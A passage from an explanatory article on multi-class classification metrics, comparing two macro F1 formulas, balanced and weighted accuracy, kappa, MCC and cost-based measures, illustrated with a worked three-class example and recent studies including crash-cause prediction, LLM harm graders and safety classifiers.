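| Mean of the class F1 scores | 0.554 | 0.585 | Macro F1 |
| Harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall | 0.554 | 0.626 | Macro F1 |

Speech researchers generally use "weighted accuracy" to mean overall accuracy, where the weights apply to classes, while some image researchers use it to mean macro accuracy, where the weights apply to items. Lombardo and colleagues use it for a third quantity, with weights based on the costs of errors. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* adds a "Balanced Accuracy Weighted", which multiplies each recall by its class's frequency, adds the results and divides by the number of classes. The weighted sum is already overall accuracy, so after the extra division a perfect classifier with four classes would score only 0.25.

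The third row of the table is the most misleading. Researchers calculate it by splitting the problem into yes-or-no questions ("is this an A or not?") and averaging the accuracy across them. *When AI Evaluates Its Own Work* (2025), which compares a model's judgments of AI-written physics exercises with reference labels, calculates accuracy this way to account for its unbalanced data.

The formula doesn't do that. When each item has one true class and gets one label, every mistake counts as wrong on two of the K questions, the one about its true class and the one about its predicted class. The mean accuracy is therefore:

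1 − (2/K) × (1 − overall accuracy)

This score depends only on overall accuracy and the number of classes, so it always ranks systems in the same order as overall accuracy and gives rare classes no extra weight. With more than two classes, it is also higher than overall accuracy for any system that makes errors. With four classes, as for one of the judgments in the physics study, an overall accuracy of 0.60 becomes 0.80. With ten classes, a system that is wrong on every item scores 0.80. In the A, B, C example, always answering A scores 0.933, a little more than X. The physics study also reports the mean of the class F1 scores, which counts every class equally.

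### The two macro F1 formulas

The last two rows of the table are both called macro F1. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, name the mean of the class F1 scores "averaged F1" and the harmonic mean of macro precision (the mean of the class precisions) and macro recall "F1 of averages". scikit-learn's macro F1 is averaged F1, but *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* defines macro F1 as F1 of averages. (Its printed equation contains a slip and, taken literally, gives 0.125 when macro precision and macro recall are both 0.5.)

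Opitz and Burst prove that F1 of averages is never lower than averaged F1, and that the two are equal only if precision equals recall in every class. X's precision and recall are close in every class, so both formulas give it 0.554. Y has high recall and low precision on B and C, and the reverse on A. This mismatch lowers the F1 of each class, and therefore averaged F1. In F1 of averages, the high precision on A partly offsets the low precision on B and C, which raises Y's score by four points and more than doubles its lead over X.

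The gap between F1 of averages, which is calculated from macro precision and macro recall, and the mean of the class F1 scores can approach 0.5 for an even number of classes and 0.44 for three. In one published example with 10,200 items in two classes, a classifier assigns 10,100 items to class a, of which only 100 belong there, and 100 items to class b, all correctly. It is right on 2% of the items. Class a has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01, and class b has the reverse, so the mean of their F1 scores is about 0.02. But macro precision and macro recall are both about 0.505, so F1 of averages is also about 0.505.

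Opitz and Burst also simulated 1,000 two-class tasks with a 95/5 mix and a classifier that guesses at random. The highest F1 of averages was about 0.56 and the highest averaged F1 about 0.41. For classifiers with some skill and a milder imbalance, the two scores differed by up to two points. Gaps that size can still reorder a close competition. In the 2017 tweet task, the three systems that tied at 66.0 on averaged F1 score 67.8, 66.9 and 66.1 on F1 of averages.

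The confusion has affected at least one team, which entered a 2023 SemEval task on identifying the human values behind arguments. Opitz quotes the team's paper. They trained and validated their models without knowing that the organisers calculated macro F1 from average precision and recall, so they had tuned for a different metric from the one used to rank them.

A reader can often work out which formula a paper used if it also reports macro precision and macro recall. In a worked example, Baygin and colleagues report a macro precision of 80.1%, a macro recall of 74.4% and a macro F1 of 75.7%. The harmonic mean of that precision and recall is 77.1%, so they must have used averaged F1. Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1 because the other formula gives higher scores to classifiers with lopsided errors, and they ask researchers at least to say which one they used.

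### The gap in recent results

Three recent studies report enough detail to show how much the averages differ in practice. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to identify what drivers did wrong in road crashes (*From Narratives to Probabilistic Reasoning*). Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) tested language models that grade how harmful a text is (*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*). Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) compared metrics on standard datasets (*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*).

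| Task | Items scored | Classes | Largest class | Smallest class | Overall accuracy | Macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crash causes | 87,347 | 7 | 35,118 | 1,540 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Harm in prompts (GPT-5) | 5,000 | 4 | 4,146 | 236 | 0.918 | 0.745 |
| Harm in responses (GPT-5) | 5,000 | 4 | 4,854 | 7 | 0.934 | 0.356 |
| Forest cover | 581,012 | 7 | 283,301 | 2,747 | 0.892 | 0.843 |
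| Dry beans | 13,611 | 7 | 3,546 | 522 | 0.923 | slightly higher |
| Printed letters | 20,000 | 26 | 813 | 734 | 0.962 | 0.961 |

#### Crash causes

Chen and colleagues built text descriptions of 582,307 two-vehicle crashes in Michigan and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model, to predict the cause that police had recorded. They merged 14 official codes into broader groups, which itself affects any macro score, and held back 15% of the crashes for testing. The table compares the model with a random forest, one of four conventional classifiers they also trained.

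| Class | Test crashes | Recall | F1 | F1, random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed and stopping violations | 35,118 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Right-of-way and traffic-control violations | 32,273 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Lane and direction violations | 8,426 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Manoeuvring and signalling errors | 5,355 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| General unsafe driving | 2,515 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
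| No hazardous action | 2,120 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Both drivers took hazardous actions | 1,540 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The weighted F1 is 0.77 and the macro F1 is 0.46. The model does well on the two largest classes, which hold 77% of the test crashes, but it recognises only about 330 (5%) of the 6,175 crashes in the three smallest classes.

The abstract reports the 80% accuracy and pronounced improvements with imbalanced data. The improvement holds on average, since the best conventional classifiers had a macro F1 of 0.40, but most of it comes from lane violations and crashes with no hazardous action. On general unsafe driving and on crashes where both drivers were at fault, three of the four conventional classifiers had a higher F1 than the language model.

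The choice of macro F1 formula also makes a large difference. Calculating F1 from the model's macro precision (0.67) and macro recall (0.46) would give 0.55, nine points higher than the published figure for the same predictions.

The low recalls matter for the second half of the study, in which Chen and colleagues edited the test descriptions. Making one driver distracted raised the model's median probability for general unsafe driving by 46%, and making both drivers distracted raised its median probability for the class in which both were at fault by 57%. The model almost never recognised either class. Its probabilities for them could still carry some information, because a class can become more likely without becoming the most likely. But a traffic planner would need evidence that those probabilities are accurate, and an overall accuracy of 80% provides almost none.

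The paper gives the shares of the last two classes in the table as 0.364% and 0.264%, but it appears to have divided their test counts by the size of the whole dataset. They make up 2.4% and 1.8% of the test set.

#### Harm graders

Hu and colleagues at Microsoft collected 1,250 prompts and a chatbot's response to each. Human annotators rated every text as safe, low, medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, giving 5,000 ratings for the prompts and 5,000 for the responses. GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 then rated the same texts.

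GPT-5 was slightly more accurate on responses than on prompts, but its macro F1 on responses was less than half that on prompts. The chatbots had refused or defused most harmful requests, so annotators rated 4,854 of the response entries safe, 100 low, 39 medium and 7 high. Always answering "safe" would be 97.1% accurate on responses, compared with 93.4% for GPT-5 and 96.2% for DeepSeek. That rule would miss all 146 harmful entries, while GPT-5 flagged 70 of them.

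The class mix explains the apparent improvement. With labels reduced to safe or harmful, GPT-5 classified about 95% of prompt entries and 94% of response entries correctly. Harmful entries made up 17% of the prompts and 3% of the responses. If they had also made up 17% of the responses, and GPT-5's recall on each class had stayed the same, its accuracy on responses would have been about 87%.

The macro F1 of 0.356 also has a weakness, because the seven entries rated high carry a quarter of its weight. GPT-5 gave none of them the right level. If it had got all seven right without rating any others high, its macro F1 would have been about 0.25 higher. The annotators wrote the prompts to cover every category and level, so neither average measures how well the grader would do on ordinary traffic.

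#### Forest cover and dry beans

Liu and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation on established benchmark datasets. In the forest data, which classify patches of land by tree cover, macro F1 is five points below micro F1, which they attribute to weaker results on the less common types. In the dry bean data, where a classifier identifies seven varieties from image measurements, macro F1 is slightly above micro F1. The smallest class, Bombay, has only 522 beans, but they are much larger than the other varieties, which probably makes them easy to recognise. The letter data are a useful control because their 26 classes are nearly equal in size, and the two scores are almost identical.

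The size of the imbalance doesn't reliably predict the size of the gap. In the forest data, the largest class is 103 times the size of the smallest and the gap is 5 points, while in the crash data the ratio is only 23 and the gap is 34 points. Overlap between the crash classes, which a category like "general unsafe driving" suggests, is a more likely reason for the larger gap. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it, because the rarest crash class had roughly 7,000 training examples, about three times as many as the rarest forest class.

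### What a macro score hides

A macro score can hide large differences between classes, just as overall accuracy can. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of safety classifiers that sort harmful prompts into seven categories. The main test set has 1,176 prompts. These are the F1 scores of the 8-billion-parameter and 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier.

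| Category | Prompts | F1, 8B version | F1, 1B version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical harm | 200 | 0.775 | 0.610 |
| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.513 | 0.634 |
| Sexual content | 300 | 0.734 | 0.762 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.684 | 0.616 |
| Sensitive information | 200 | 0.389 | 0.417 |
| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.416 | 0.407 |
| Illicit acts | 100 | 0.384 | 0.366 |
| Macro F1 | 1,176 | 0.556 | 0.545 |

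The 8B version's mean of 0.556 isn't close to its score on most categories. The scores range from 0.384 to 0.775, with four above 0.5 and three near 0.4. The frequency-weighted average of 0.590 doesn't show this spread either. The larger version scores 16.5 points higher on physical harm and 12 points lower on hate and defamation, even though the two versions' macro F1 scores differ by only about one point, well within their confidence intervals. A forum worried mainly about hate speech would probably prefer the smaller, cheaper version, although the larger one has a slightly higher macro F1.

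Self-harm has half as many prompts as sensitive information but a much higher F1, so the low macro score here does not mean that the classifier fails on rare classes. People often read low macro scores that way.

da Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the definitions of the categories for the weak results. Harmful advice had an F1 of about 0.20 on their full benchmark for every model they tested, from a network with about 4 million parameters to the 8B version of Llama Guard. They argue that if models of such different sizes fail in the same way, the category is the likelier cause. Their category extends a standard one, on specialised medical, legal and financial advice, to cover any harm that takes the form of advice. Models tended to label such prompts as safe or as illicit acts, which fits the explanation. They propose going back to the narrower definition and moving advice on committing an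 act into that act's category.

The argument is plausible, but it is weakened because the models aren't independent. da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained all of their small classifiers on labels from Llama Guard 3 8B, and they acknowledge that its blind spots carry over. The small models may fail on harmful advice because Llama Guard does. The reference labels could also be the cause, since the researchers converted them from other benchmarks' categories and never checked the result against human judgment. People could relabel a sample of harmful-advice prompts under both definitions and see how often they agree, which would help separate these explanations.

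Whether the weak categories matter depends on what the classifier is for. If a company only needs to block harmful prompts, confusing two harmful categories doesn't matter. On that task, over the full benchmark, the 8B version blocked 73.6% of harmful prompts and 4.8% of harmless ones, and 99.3% of the prompts it blocked were harmful. But 91% of the prompts in that benchmark are harmful. If 1% of a company's real traffic were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, only about 13% of the blocked prompts would be harmful.

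## Formal analysis and expert guidance: which metrics to report beside the headline

Any headline average leaves out most of the information in the confusion matrix, so readers need a few other figures beside it. The table gives the usual choices for classifiers X and Y from the A, B, C example, and for the rule that always answers A.

| Metric | X | Y | Always answer A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
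| Overall accuracy | 0.899 | 0.839 | 0.900 |
| Macro accuracy | 0.550 | 0.767 | 0.333 |
| Worst-class recall | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0 |
| Geometric mean of recalls | 0.456 | 0.764 | 0 |
| Macro F1 | 0.554 | 0.585 | 0.316 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.898 | 0.866 | 0.853 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.441 | 0.430 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | 0.441 | 0.473 | 0 |

(The MCC formula gives 0/0 for the constant rule, which software usually reports as 0.)

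X leads on overall accuracy, weighted F1 and kappa, and Y leads on the other five metrics. Counting the metrics each one leads on doesn't show which is better, because most of the metrics combine the same recalls and precisions with different weights.

### Class recalls and the confusion matrix

When there are only a few classes, recall for each class is the most useful addition to the headline metric. A reader can use the recalls to calculate macro accuracy, or the accuracy for any class mix, but can't recover them from an average. Opitz recommends reporting them because they carry over to data with a different class mix.

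Per-class recalls need item counts beside them, because X's recall of 0.20 on C is based on only 20 items. If X had correctly classified 400 of 2,000 items, the same recall would be accurate to within about 0.02.

Unlike recalls, the confusion matrix shows which wrong labels a classifier gave to each class. X, for example, labelled 10 As as C, more than twice the number of Cs it got right. *Metrics reloaded* asks researchers to report the full matrix whenever a classifier outputs labels. Readers can calculate every score in the table above from it, so they can choose a different headline if they disagree with the one given. The matrix should contain counts, because readers can't calculate precision from row percentages without the class sizes. A matrix for 100 classes has 10,000 cells, so researchers would have to publish it as a file and print only the largest confusions.

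Worst-class recall suits applications where every class has to reach some minimum, but it is too pessimistic when there are many small classes. If ten classes each have a true recall of 0.80 and 20 test items, the lowest measured recall will typically be about 0.65 by chance alone.

The geometric mean is the Kth root of the product of the K recalls. That product is the chance of getting every answer right on one random item from each class, which is 9.5% for X and 44.6% for Y. Opitz suggests the geometric mean when it's important to do well on every class. But a single recall of zero makes the score zero, so most systems might score zero on a task with hundreds of classes.

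### F1, kappa and MCC

Macro F1 takes precision into account, while macro-averaged and frequency-weighted accuracy do not. Y has low precision on B (0.39) and C (0.22), so its lead over X shrinks from 22 points in macro accuracy to 3 points in macro F1. The F1 scores on A, B and C are 0.910, 0.515 and 0.329 for Y, and 0.948, 0.503 and 0.211 for X.

F1 counts a missed item and a false alarm equally. On C, X misses 16 items and raises 14 false alarms, while Y misses 6 and raises 51, but a reader can't see these error patterns from the F1 scores. A paper should also state which formula it uses, since two different ones are called macro F1.

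Weighted F1 is less useful because it gives class A 90% of the weight, so the rule that always answers A scores 0.853. Opitz found no clear reason to prefer it to overall accuracy, which is easier to interpret.

Cohen's kappa compares accuracy with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (overall accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The chance term is the sum, over all classes, of each class's share of the items times its share of the classifier's answers. It is 0.819 for X, which answers A 90.3% of the time, and 0.717 for Y, which answers A 78.2% of the time. X's accuracy is 0.080 above chance out of a possible 0.181, and Y's is 0.122 above out of a possible 0.283.

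Kappa corrects for guessing, but it still depends on the class mix. Opitz shows that if all classes were the same size, kappa would equal the adjusted macro accuracy, which is 0.325 for X and 0.650 for Y. On the actual evaluation set, the two classifiers have nearly the same kappa.

MCC has the same numerator as kappa but a different denominator:

MCC = (overall accuracy − chance) / √((1 − Σp_k²)(1 − Σb_k²))

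Here p_k is the share of items in class k and b_k is the share of answers that name it. With two classes, MCC is the ordinary correlation between the predicted and the true labels. Y's MCC is 0.032 higher than X's, but its kappa is 0.010 lower. Each classifier's kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.04 to 0.05, so neither gap is good evidence of a difference. A reader who saw only kappa and MCC would conclude that X and Y are about equally good, even though Y's recall on C is three and a half times X's.

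*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* raises a stronger objection to MCC. Suppose a test set has 500 items in each of two classes. System A gets 225 items wrong in each class. System B gets every item of the first class right and 450 items of the second wrong. Both have an overall and a macro accuracy of 0.55, but A has an MCC of 0.10 and B has 0.23. Ferrer considers this unreasonable, because how often a system predicts a given class is neither good nor bad in itself.

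All 50 items that the lopsided system assigns to the second class belong there, so a user who acts only on those answers might well prefer it. For that user, reporting precision or penalizing false alarms heavily would be clearer than relying on a side effect of MCC's denominator.

### Formal properties

Opitz defines five properties that people seem to expect from a metric, especially one they call "macro", and works out which metrics have them.

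- Adding a wrong answer never raises the score.
- The score depends on which classes the right and wrong answers fall in.
- The score is an unweighted average of one score per class.
- The score stays the same when only the class mix changes.
- Guessing has a known score, or a known maximum, that depends at most on the number of classes K.

| Metric | Added error never helps | Sensitive to classes | Average over classes | Unchanged by class mix | Score for guessing |
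| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall accuracy | yes | no | no | no | not fixed |
| Macro accuracy | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1/K |
| Geometric mean of recalls | yes | yes | yes | yes | at most 1/K |
| Macro precision | yes | yes | yes | no | 1/K |
| Macro F1 (mean of class F1s) | yes | yes | yes | no | at most 1/K |
| Macro F1 (F1 of averages) | yes | yes | no | no | 1/K |
| Weighted F1 | no | yes | no | no | not fixed |
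| Kappa | no | yes | no | no | 0 |
| MCC | no | yes | no | no | 0 |

(The geometric mean counts as an average over classes because Opitz's definition covers several kinds of mean.)

Macro accuracy has all five properties, but this doesn't prove it is the best metric. Opitz designed four of them to describe what people want from macro metrics, so overall accuracy was bound to do badly. Someone whose evaluation set has the right class mix doesn't need a score that ignores the mix.

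The failures in the first column are more surprising. A classifier that answers A for every item has a kappa of 0. If we add one B to the set and the classifier labels it C, kappa rises to 0.009 and MCC to 0.046, even though the only change is an extra mistake. The classifier's answers are now slightly less uniform, so the chance term falls faster than accuracy does. Weighted F1 can also rise after an extra error, but Opitz's formula implies that this is possible only when the score is below 0.5. These effects are too small to matter for X and Y, but they matter more for weak systems, where a researcher may be checking whether a model has learned anything.

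#### Properties that exclude each other

Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2021), in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, drew up a different list and proved that no two-class metric can have all of it. Three of their properties conflict:

- Monotonicity, which means that correcting an error always raises the score.
- A constant baseline, which means that random guesses have the same expected score however often they name each class.
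- Distance, which means that a linear transformation of the score, such as one minus the score, behaves like a distance between two sets of labels.

Overall accuracy has the distance property, but macro accuracy doesn't. This property is useful when the answer key contains errors. If a classifier agrees with the annotators on 90% of items and the annotators are right on 95%, the classifier must be right on at least 85%.

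The proof uses a set of n items with one true positive. If the baseline is constant, flagging one item at random and flagging two at random must have the same expected score. With the distance property, this implies that missing the positive and raising two false alarms scores at least as well as missing it and raising one, which violates monotonicity.

Overall accuracy lacks the constant baseline property, and macro accuracy lacks the distance property. Gösgens and colleagues recommend giving up distance in most cases. They favour MCC for two classes and, for more than two, a new score called symmetric balanced accuracy, the mean of macro accuracy and macro precision. It is 0.554 for X and 0.648 for Y. Their list of properties doesn't include staying the same when the class mix changes, and symmetric balanced accuracy can change with the mix because it includes precision. It is symmetric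 because swapping the predicted and true labels doesn't change it, which is of little use when one set of labels is a trusted answer key.

They applied six decision thresholds to a rain forecasting model at the Russian company Yandex and compared the resulting classifiers over 12 days and 12 forecast horizons. Overall and macro accuracy disagreed about which of two thresholds was better in 96.5% of comparisons, while F1, kappa and MCC disagreed with each other in only 3% to 7%. The disagreement between the two accuracies partly reflects the use of one model at several thresholds, since overall accuracy was higher at high thresholds and macro accuracy at low ones. The results still suggest that reporting both accuracies adds a lot of information, while reporting F1, kappa and MCC together adds little.

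#### Averages that rank systems unsoundly

Piérard, Halin and colleagues (2024), in *Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking*, propose another test of a score. If a hybrid picks at random which of two systems answers each item, a sound score should never rank the hybrid above the better system or below the worse one.

With two classes, overall accuracy, precision, recall and F1 always give a hybrid of two systems a score between theirs. Macro accuracy and kappa do so only if all the systems face the same class proportions, and MCC and the geometric mean can fail even then. The lopsided system in Ferrer's example has an MCC of 0.23, as does its mirror image, which gets the second class right and misses 450 items of the first. An equal mix of the two errs equally on both classes, but its MCC is only 0.10.

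Piérard and colleagues also warn that averaging sound scores usually produces an unsound one. This is a problem for macro F1, which averages a sound two-class score over the classes. On a test set with 500 items in each of two classes, a classifier that always picks the same class has a macro F1 of 0.333, whichever class it picks. Choosing between the classes by coin toss scores 0.5, although it uses no more information about the items.

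Macro accuracy avoids this problem on a single evaluation set, however many classes there are, because it is then a weighted count of right answers. It doesn't avoid the problem when researchers pool sets with different class mixes. Suppose a skin classifier ignores the lesions and answers "mole" for 90% of images from clinic 1, where 90% are moles, and "melanoma" for 90% of images from clinic 2, where 90% are melanomas. Its macro accuracy in each clinic is 0.5, the chance level. If the clinics supply equal numbers of images, its recall on both classes in the pooled data is 0.82, and so is its macro accuracy. A paper that combines several sources should therefore report the recall on each class for each source.

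Failing this test is a good reason not to use macro F1 or MCC to choose between closely matched systems that favour different classes, but it doesn't justify banning a metric, because nobody is likely to deploy a classifier that guesses at random.

### Precision at the target mix

Someone who receives the label C wants to know how likely it is to be correct. This probability is the precision for C, and it depends on the class mix. The table covers the evaluation set's mix, the 60/25/15 target mix, and two additional mixes.

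| Share of A, B and C | X's precision on C | Y's precision on C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 97.8%, 2%, 0.2% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 90%, 8%, 2% (evaluation set) | 0.222 | 0.215 |
| 60%, 25%, 15% (target mix) | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Equal shares | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Y correctly labels 70% of the Cs and mislabels 5% of the As and 7.5% of the Bs as C. If the three classes were equally common, its precision on C would be 0.70/(0.70 + 0.05 + 0.075) = 0.85. The evaluation set has 45 As for every C, so the mislabeled As far outnumber the correctly labeled Cs. Precision on C is therefore 0.215 on this set, a figure that mostly reflects its mix of classes.

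Macro F1 has the same weakness. On the evaluation set it is 0.554 for X and 0.585 for Y, which looks like a near tie. At the target mix of 60/25/15 it is 0.572 for X and 0.760 for Y, and at equal class shares it is 0.509 and 0.766. Opitz suggests recalculating precision and F1 at equal shares, which removes the effect of the evaluation set's mix and makes scores comparable between datasets. But equal shares are also an arbitrary mix, so the target mix is a better choice when the user has one.

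#### A classifier with precision from 93% to 13%

Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, show how much precision can vary within one classifier. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of security risks in software built on large language models, ranked by experts. To compare that ranking with actual events, Lambros and Wilson had three language models sort 6,639 reported incidents into 20 categories, plus one for anything out of scope.

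They hand-checked 323 of the labels and combined the results with a set of 1,200 incidents that a reviewer had labelled. Precision was 93% on two categories, one of which was prompt injection (hiding instructions in a model's input). It was below 50% on four:

| Category | Precision | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe requests made through images, audio or video | 44% | overlaps with misinformation and with AI used as a weapon |
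| Fine-tuning that undermines a model's safety training | 33% | only one label checked |
| Exposure of hidden instructions | 31% | attackers often expose hidden instructions in order to inject new ones |
| Weaknesses in vector stores and embeddings | 13% | confused with poisoned data and general data faults |

Only about one in eight incidents labelled as vector-store weaknesses belonged in that category, so counting those labels would mostly count other problems. Lambros and Wilson correct each category's count for both precision and recall. In a simple version of this correction, 100 labels at 13% precision contain 13 real cases, and if recall is 50%, there should be 26 real cases in total.

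Some of these precisions are very uncertain. The 33% has a 90% interval from 3% to 78%, so it is almost useless as a measurement. All 323 hand-checked labels came from security databases, and none came from the 342 incidents in a database of AI harms, which has a very different mix of categories. Lambros and Wilson treated precision on those incidents as unknown, which is what the calculation for Y would suggest.

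The same study compared four language models with the method behind the existing ranking, and none matched that method's balanced accuracy of 0.863. But that method never uses the out-of-scope label, so its recall is zero on a class that makes up about 38% of the reviewed incidents, and its overall accuracy can't be much above 62%. One of the language models recognised 49% of the out-of-scope incidents. A reader who saw only the 0.863 couldn't tell any of this. The paper gives 0.5 as the chance level for balanced accuracy, so the figure is probably an average of two-class scores rather than a mean of the class recalls, which would have a chance level of about 0.05. Lambros and Wilson report the zero recall openly and argue that it doesn't change the order of the categories.

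### Scores for probabilities

Every metric so far is calculated from predicted labels, which depend on the developer's decision rule as well as on the model. Scoring the probabilities behind those labels helps to separate the model's effect from the rule's.

The main metrics for a model's predicted probabilities are log loss and the Brier score. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true class. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, counted as 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. Both are strictly proper, meaning the correct probabilities have a better expected score than any others, so a developer can't expect to improve either score by exaggerating the model's confidence.

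Log loss and Brier score are hard to interpret without a baseline. For classes with shares of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, a model that always gives those shares as its probabilities has a log loss of 0.375 and a Brier score of 0.183. X and Y would need to beat those scores, but we can't check because their confusion matrices contain only labels, not probabilities. Both scores also weight every item equally, so a model can have a good Brier score mainly because it is right about A, as with overall accuracy.

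The area under the ROC curve (AUC) doesn't change with the class mix, but it doesn't show whether a classifier's probabilities are consistently too high or too low. A calibration plot shows this by comparing the predicted probabilities with the observed frequencies.

### A medical argument against fixed-threshold summaries

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the strictest guidance on metrics that score predicted labels. It assesses 32 metrics for medical models that estimate the probability of one event, such as a tumour being malignant. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025 with the same recommendations.

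Of the 32 metrics assessed, 17 are proper and also either measure statistical performance alone or properly account for the costs of errors. Fourteen meet only one of these two criteria, and F1 meets neither. Metrics that summarise labels are not proper at clinically relevant thresholds, except that overall accuracy is proper at a threshold of 0.5 and macro accuracy is proper at a threshold equal to the prevalence.

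The main example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend advanced surgery when the probability is at least 10%, which means accepting nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold, the model flagged 414 of these tumours and missed 20. It also flagged 164 benign tumours.

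The overall accuracy is 0.79 and the macro accuracy 0.80. They nearly agree because the classes are almost equal in size, but neither reflects the decision doctors face. If a missed malignancy counts as 9 units of harm and an unnecessary operation as 1, ADNEX's errors total 344 units, compared with 460 for giving every woman advanced surgery. A hypothetical rule that misses 43 malignant tumours and flags 92 benign ones would have a higher accuracy, 0.85, but its errors would total 479 units, which is worse than operating on everyone. Neither average is therefore a safe guide when some errors do much more harm than others, even if the classes are balanced.

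Van Calster and colleagues also corrected ADNEX's probabilities, which had been too low. All the strictly proper scores improved. Sensitivity (recall on the malignant tumours) rose and specificity (recall on the benign ones) fell. Nearly all the summaries based on labels got worse, probably because the higher probabilities moved more benign tumours above the 10% threshold. A researcher choosing by accuracy or F1 would have rejected the correction.

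They instead recommend the AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of the probabilities for each outcome, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit. Net benefit is the share of patients who are true positives minus a weighted share who are false positives. Here the weight is one ninth, which gives 0.44 for ADNEX and 0.43 for operating on everyone. Reports may also include sensitivity and specificity, or the precision of each of the two answers, as description.

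### Where the expert guidance disagrees

| Guidance | Written for | Main recommendation | Beside it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opitz | Label-based tasks with any number of classes | State the formula and argue for it from the expected class mix | Both accuracies, and class recalls if there are few classes |
| *Metrics reloaded* | Biomedical images | Expected cost if some confusions are worse than others, otherwise overall accuracy, macro accuracy or MCC, depending on the class mix | A score for each class, AUC, calibration if relevant, and the full confusion matrix |
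| Van Calster and colleagues | Medical probabilities for two outcomes | AUC, calibration plot, probability plot and net benefit | Sensitivity and specificity, or precisions, as description only |
| *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* | Any classifier | Normalised expected cost, with stated costs and class mix | Proper scores for the probabilities |

The sharpest disagreement is over whether to report a summary of the labels at all. Opitz and *Metrics reloaded* both expect one, while Van Calster and colleagues treat every such summary as potentially misleading. Van Calster, Collins and three of their co-authors also co-wrote *Metrics reloaded*, as did Ferrer, so this isn't a dispute between fields that don't talk to each other.

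Much of the difference between Van Calster and colleagues' advice and Opitz's comes from the setting. Van Calster and colleagues assume that the model outputs a probability, that it supports one known decision, and that doctors can say roughly how bad each error is. In that setting, a summary that ignores how bad the errors are leaves out information for no reason. Opitz mostly has competitions in mind, where organisers receive only labels, so they can't draw a calibration plot. They also don't know who will use the system, and with three classes of tweet, people may not agree on how bad any error is. Van Calster and colleagues expect many of their principles to extend to more than two outcomes, but they don't work this out. Opitz's advice is easier to follow for X and Y, which have three classes and come with only labels. If the developers had kept the probabilities, a calibration plot for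 each class would be worth adding.

Experts disagree sharply about MCC. *Metrics reloaded* lists it as an option, and Gösgens and colleagues recommend it for two classes. Ferrer calls it a poor metric, Van Calster and colleagues class it as improper, and Piérard and colleagues conclude that it can't be used for ranking. Its supporters value its fixed score of zero for guessing, but adjusted macro accuracy has the same property and is much easier to explain. The objections therefore seem stronger, at least for a headline metric.

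Ferrer agrees with Van Calster and colleagues that costs should be explicit, but they differ on how to show them. For a given dataset, threshold and set of costs, net benefit and expected cost rank systems identically. Ferrer prefers normalised expected cost because a value of 1 always means "no better than a constant rule", while net benefit has no such fixed point. Van Calster and colleagues point out that people who use expected cost often pick the threshold that minimises it, which hides bad calibration. For ADNEX that threshold was 6%, but the costs imply 10%, which would raise expected cost from 0.35 to about 0.38 per patient. Fixing the threshold in advance avoids this problem.

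Consensus doesn't resolve these disputes. *Metrics reloaded* was developed through a Delphi process, in which 73 experts answered repeated rounds of questionnaires, and no more than 7% disagreed with any part of the final version. Yet *Metrics reloaded* acknowledges that there is no quantitative way to test whether one set of metrics is better than another. All four sources still recommend choosing metrics to suit the application, and none treats uneven classes alone as sufficient reason to use a macro average.

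### A worked report for X and Y

If the developers expect a mix of 60% A, 25% B and 15% C and consider all errors equally serious, the headline should be accuracy re-weighted to that mix. In a paper, the results could look like this, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | X | Y | Always answer A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Accuracy at the target mix** | **0.725** (0.69–0.76) | **0.803** (0.76–0.84) | 0.600 |
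| Macro accuracy | 0.550 (0.48–0.62) | 0.767 (0.69–0.84) | 0.333 |
| Overall accuracy, evaluation set | 0.899 (0.88–0.92) | 0.839 (0.82–0.86) | 0.900 |
| Recall on A | 855/900 = 0.95 (0.93–0.96) | 765/900 = 0.85 (0.83–0.87) | 1 |
| Recall on B | 40/80 = 0.50 (0.39–0.61) | 60/80 = 0.75 (0.65–0.83) | 0 |
| Recall on C | 4/20 = 0.20 (0.08–0.42) | 14/20 = 0.70 (0.48–0.85) | 0 |
| Precision on A at the target mix | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
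| Precision on B at the target mix | 0.70 | 0.69 | none |
| Precision on C at the target mix | 0.61 (0.34–0.82) | 0.68 (0.58–0.77) | none |

The text beside it could be short:

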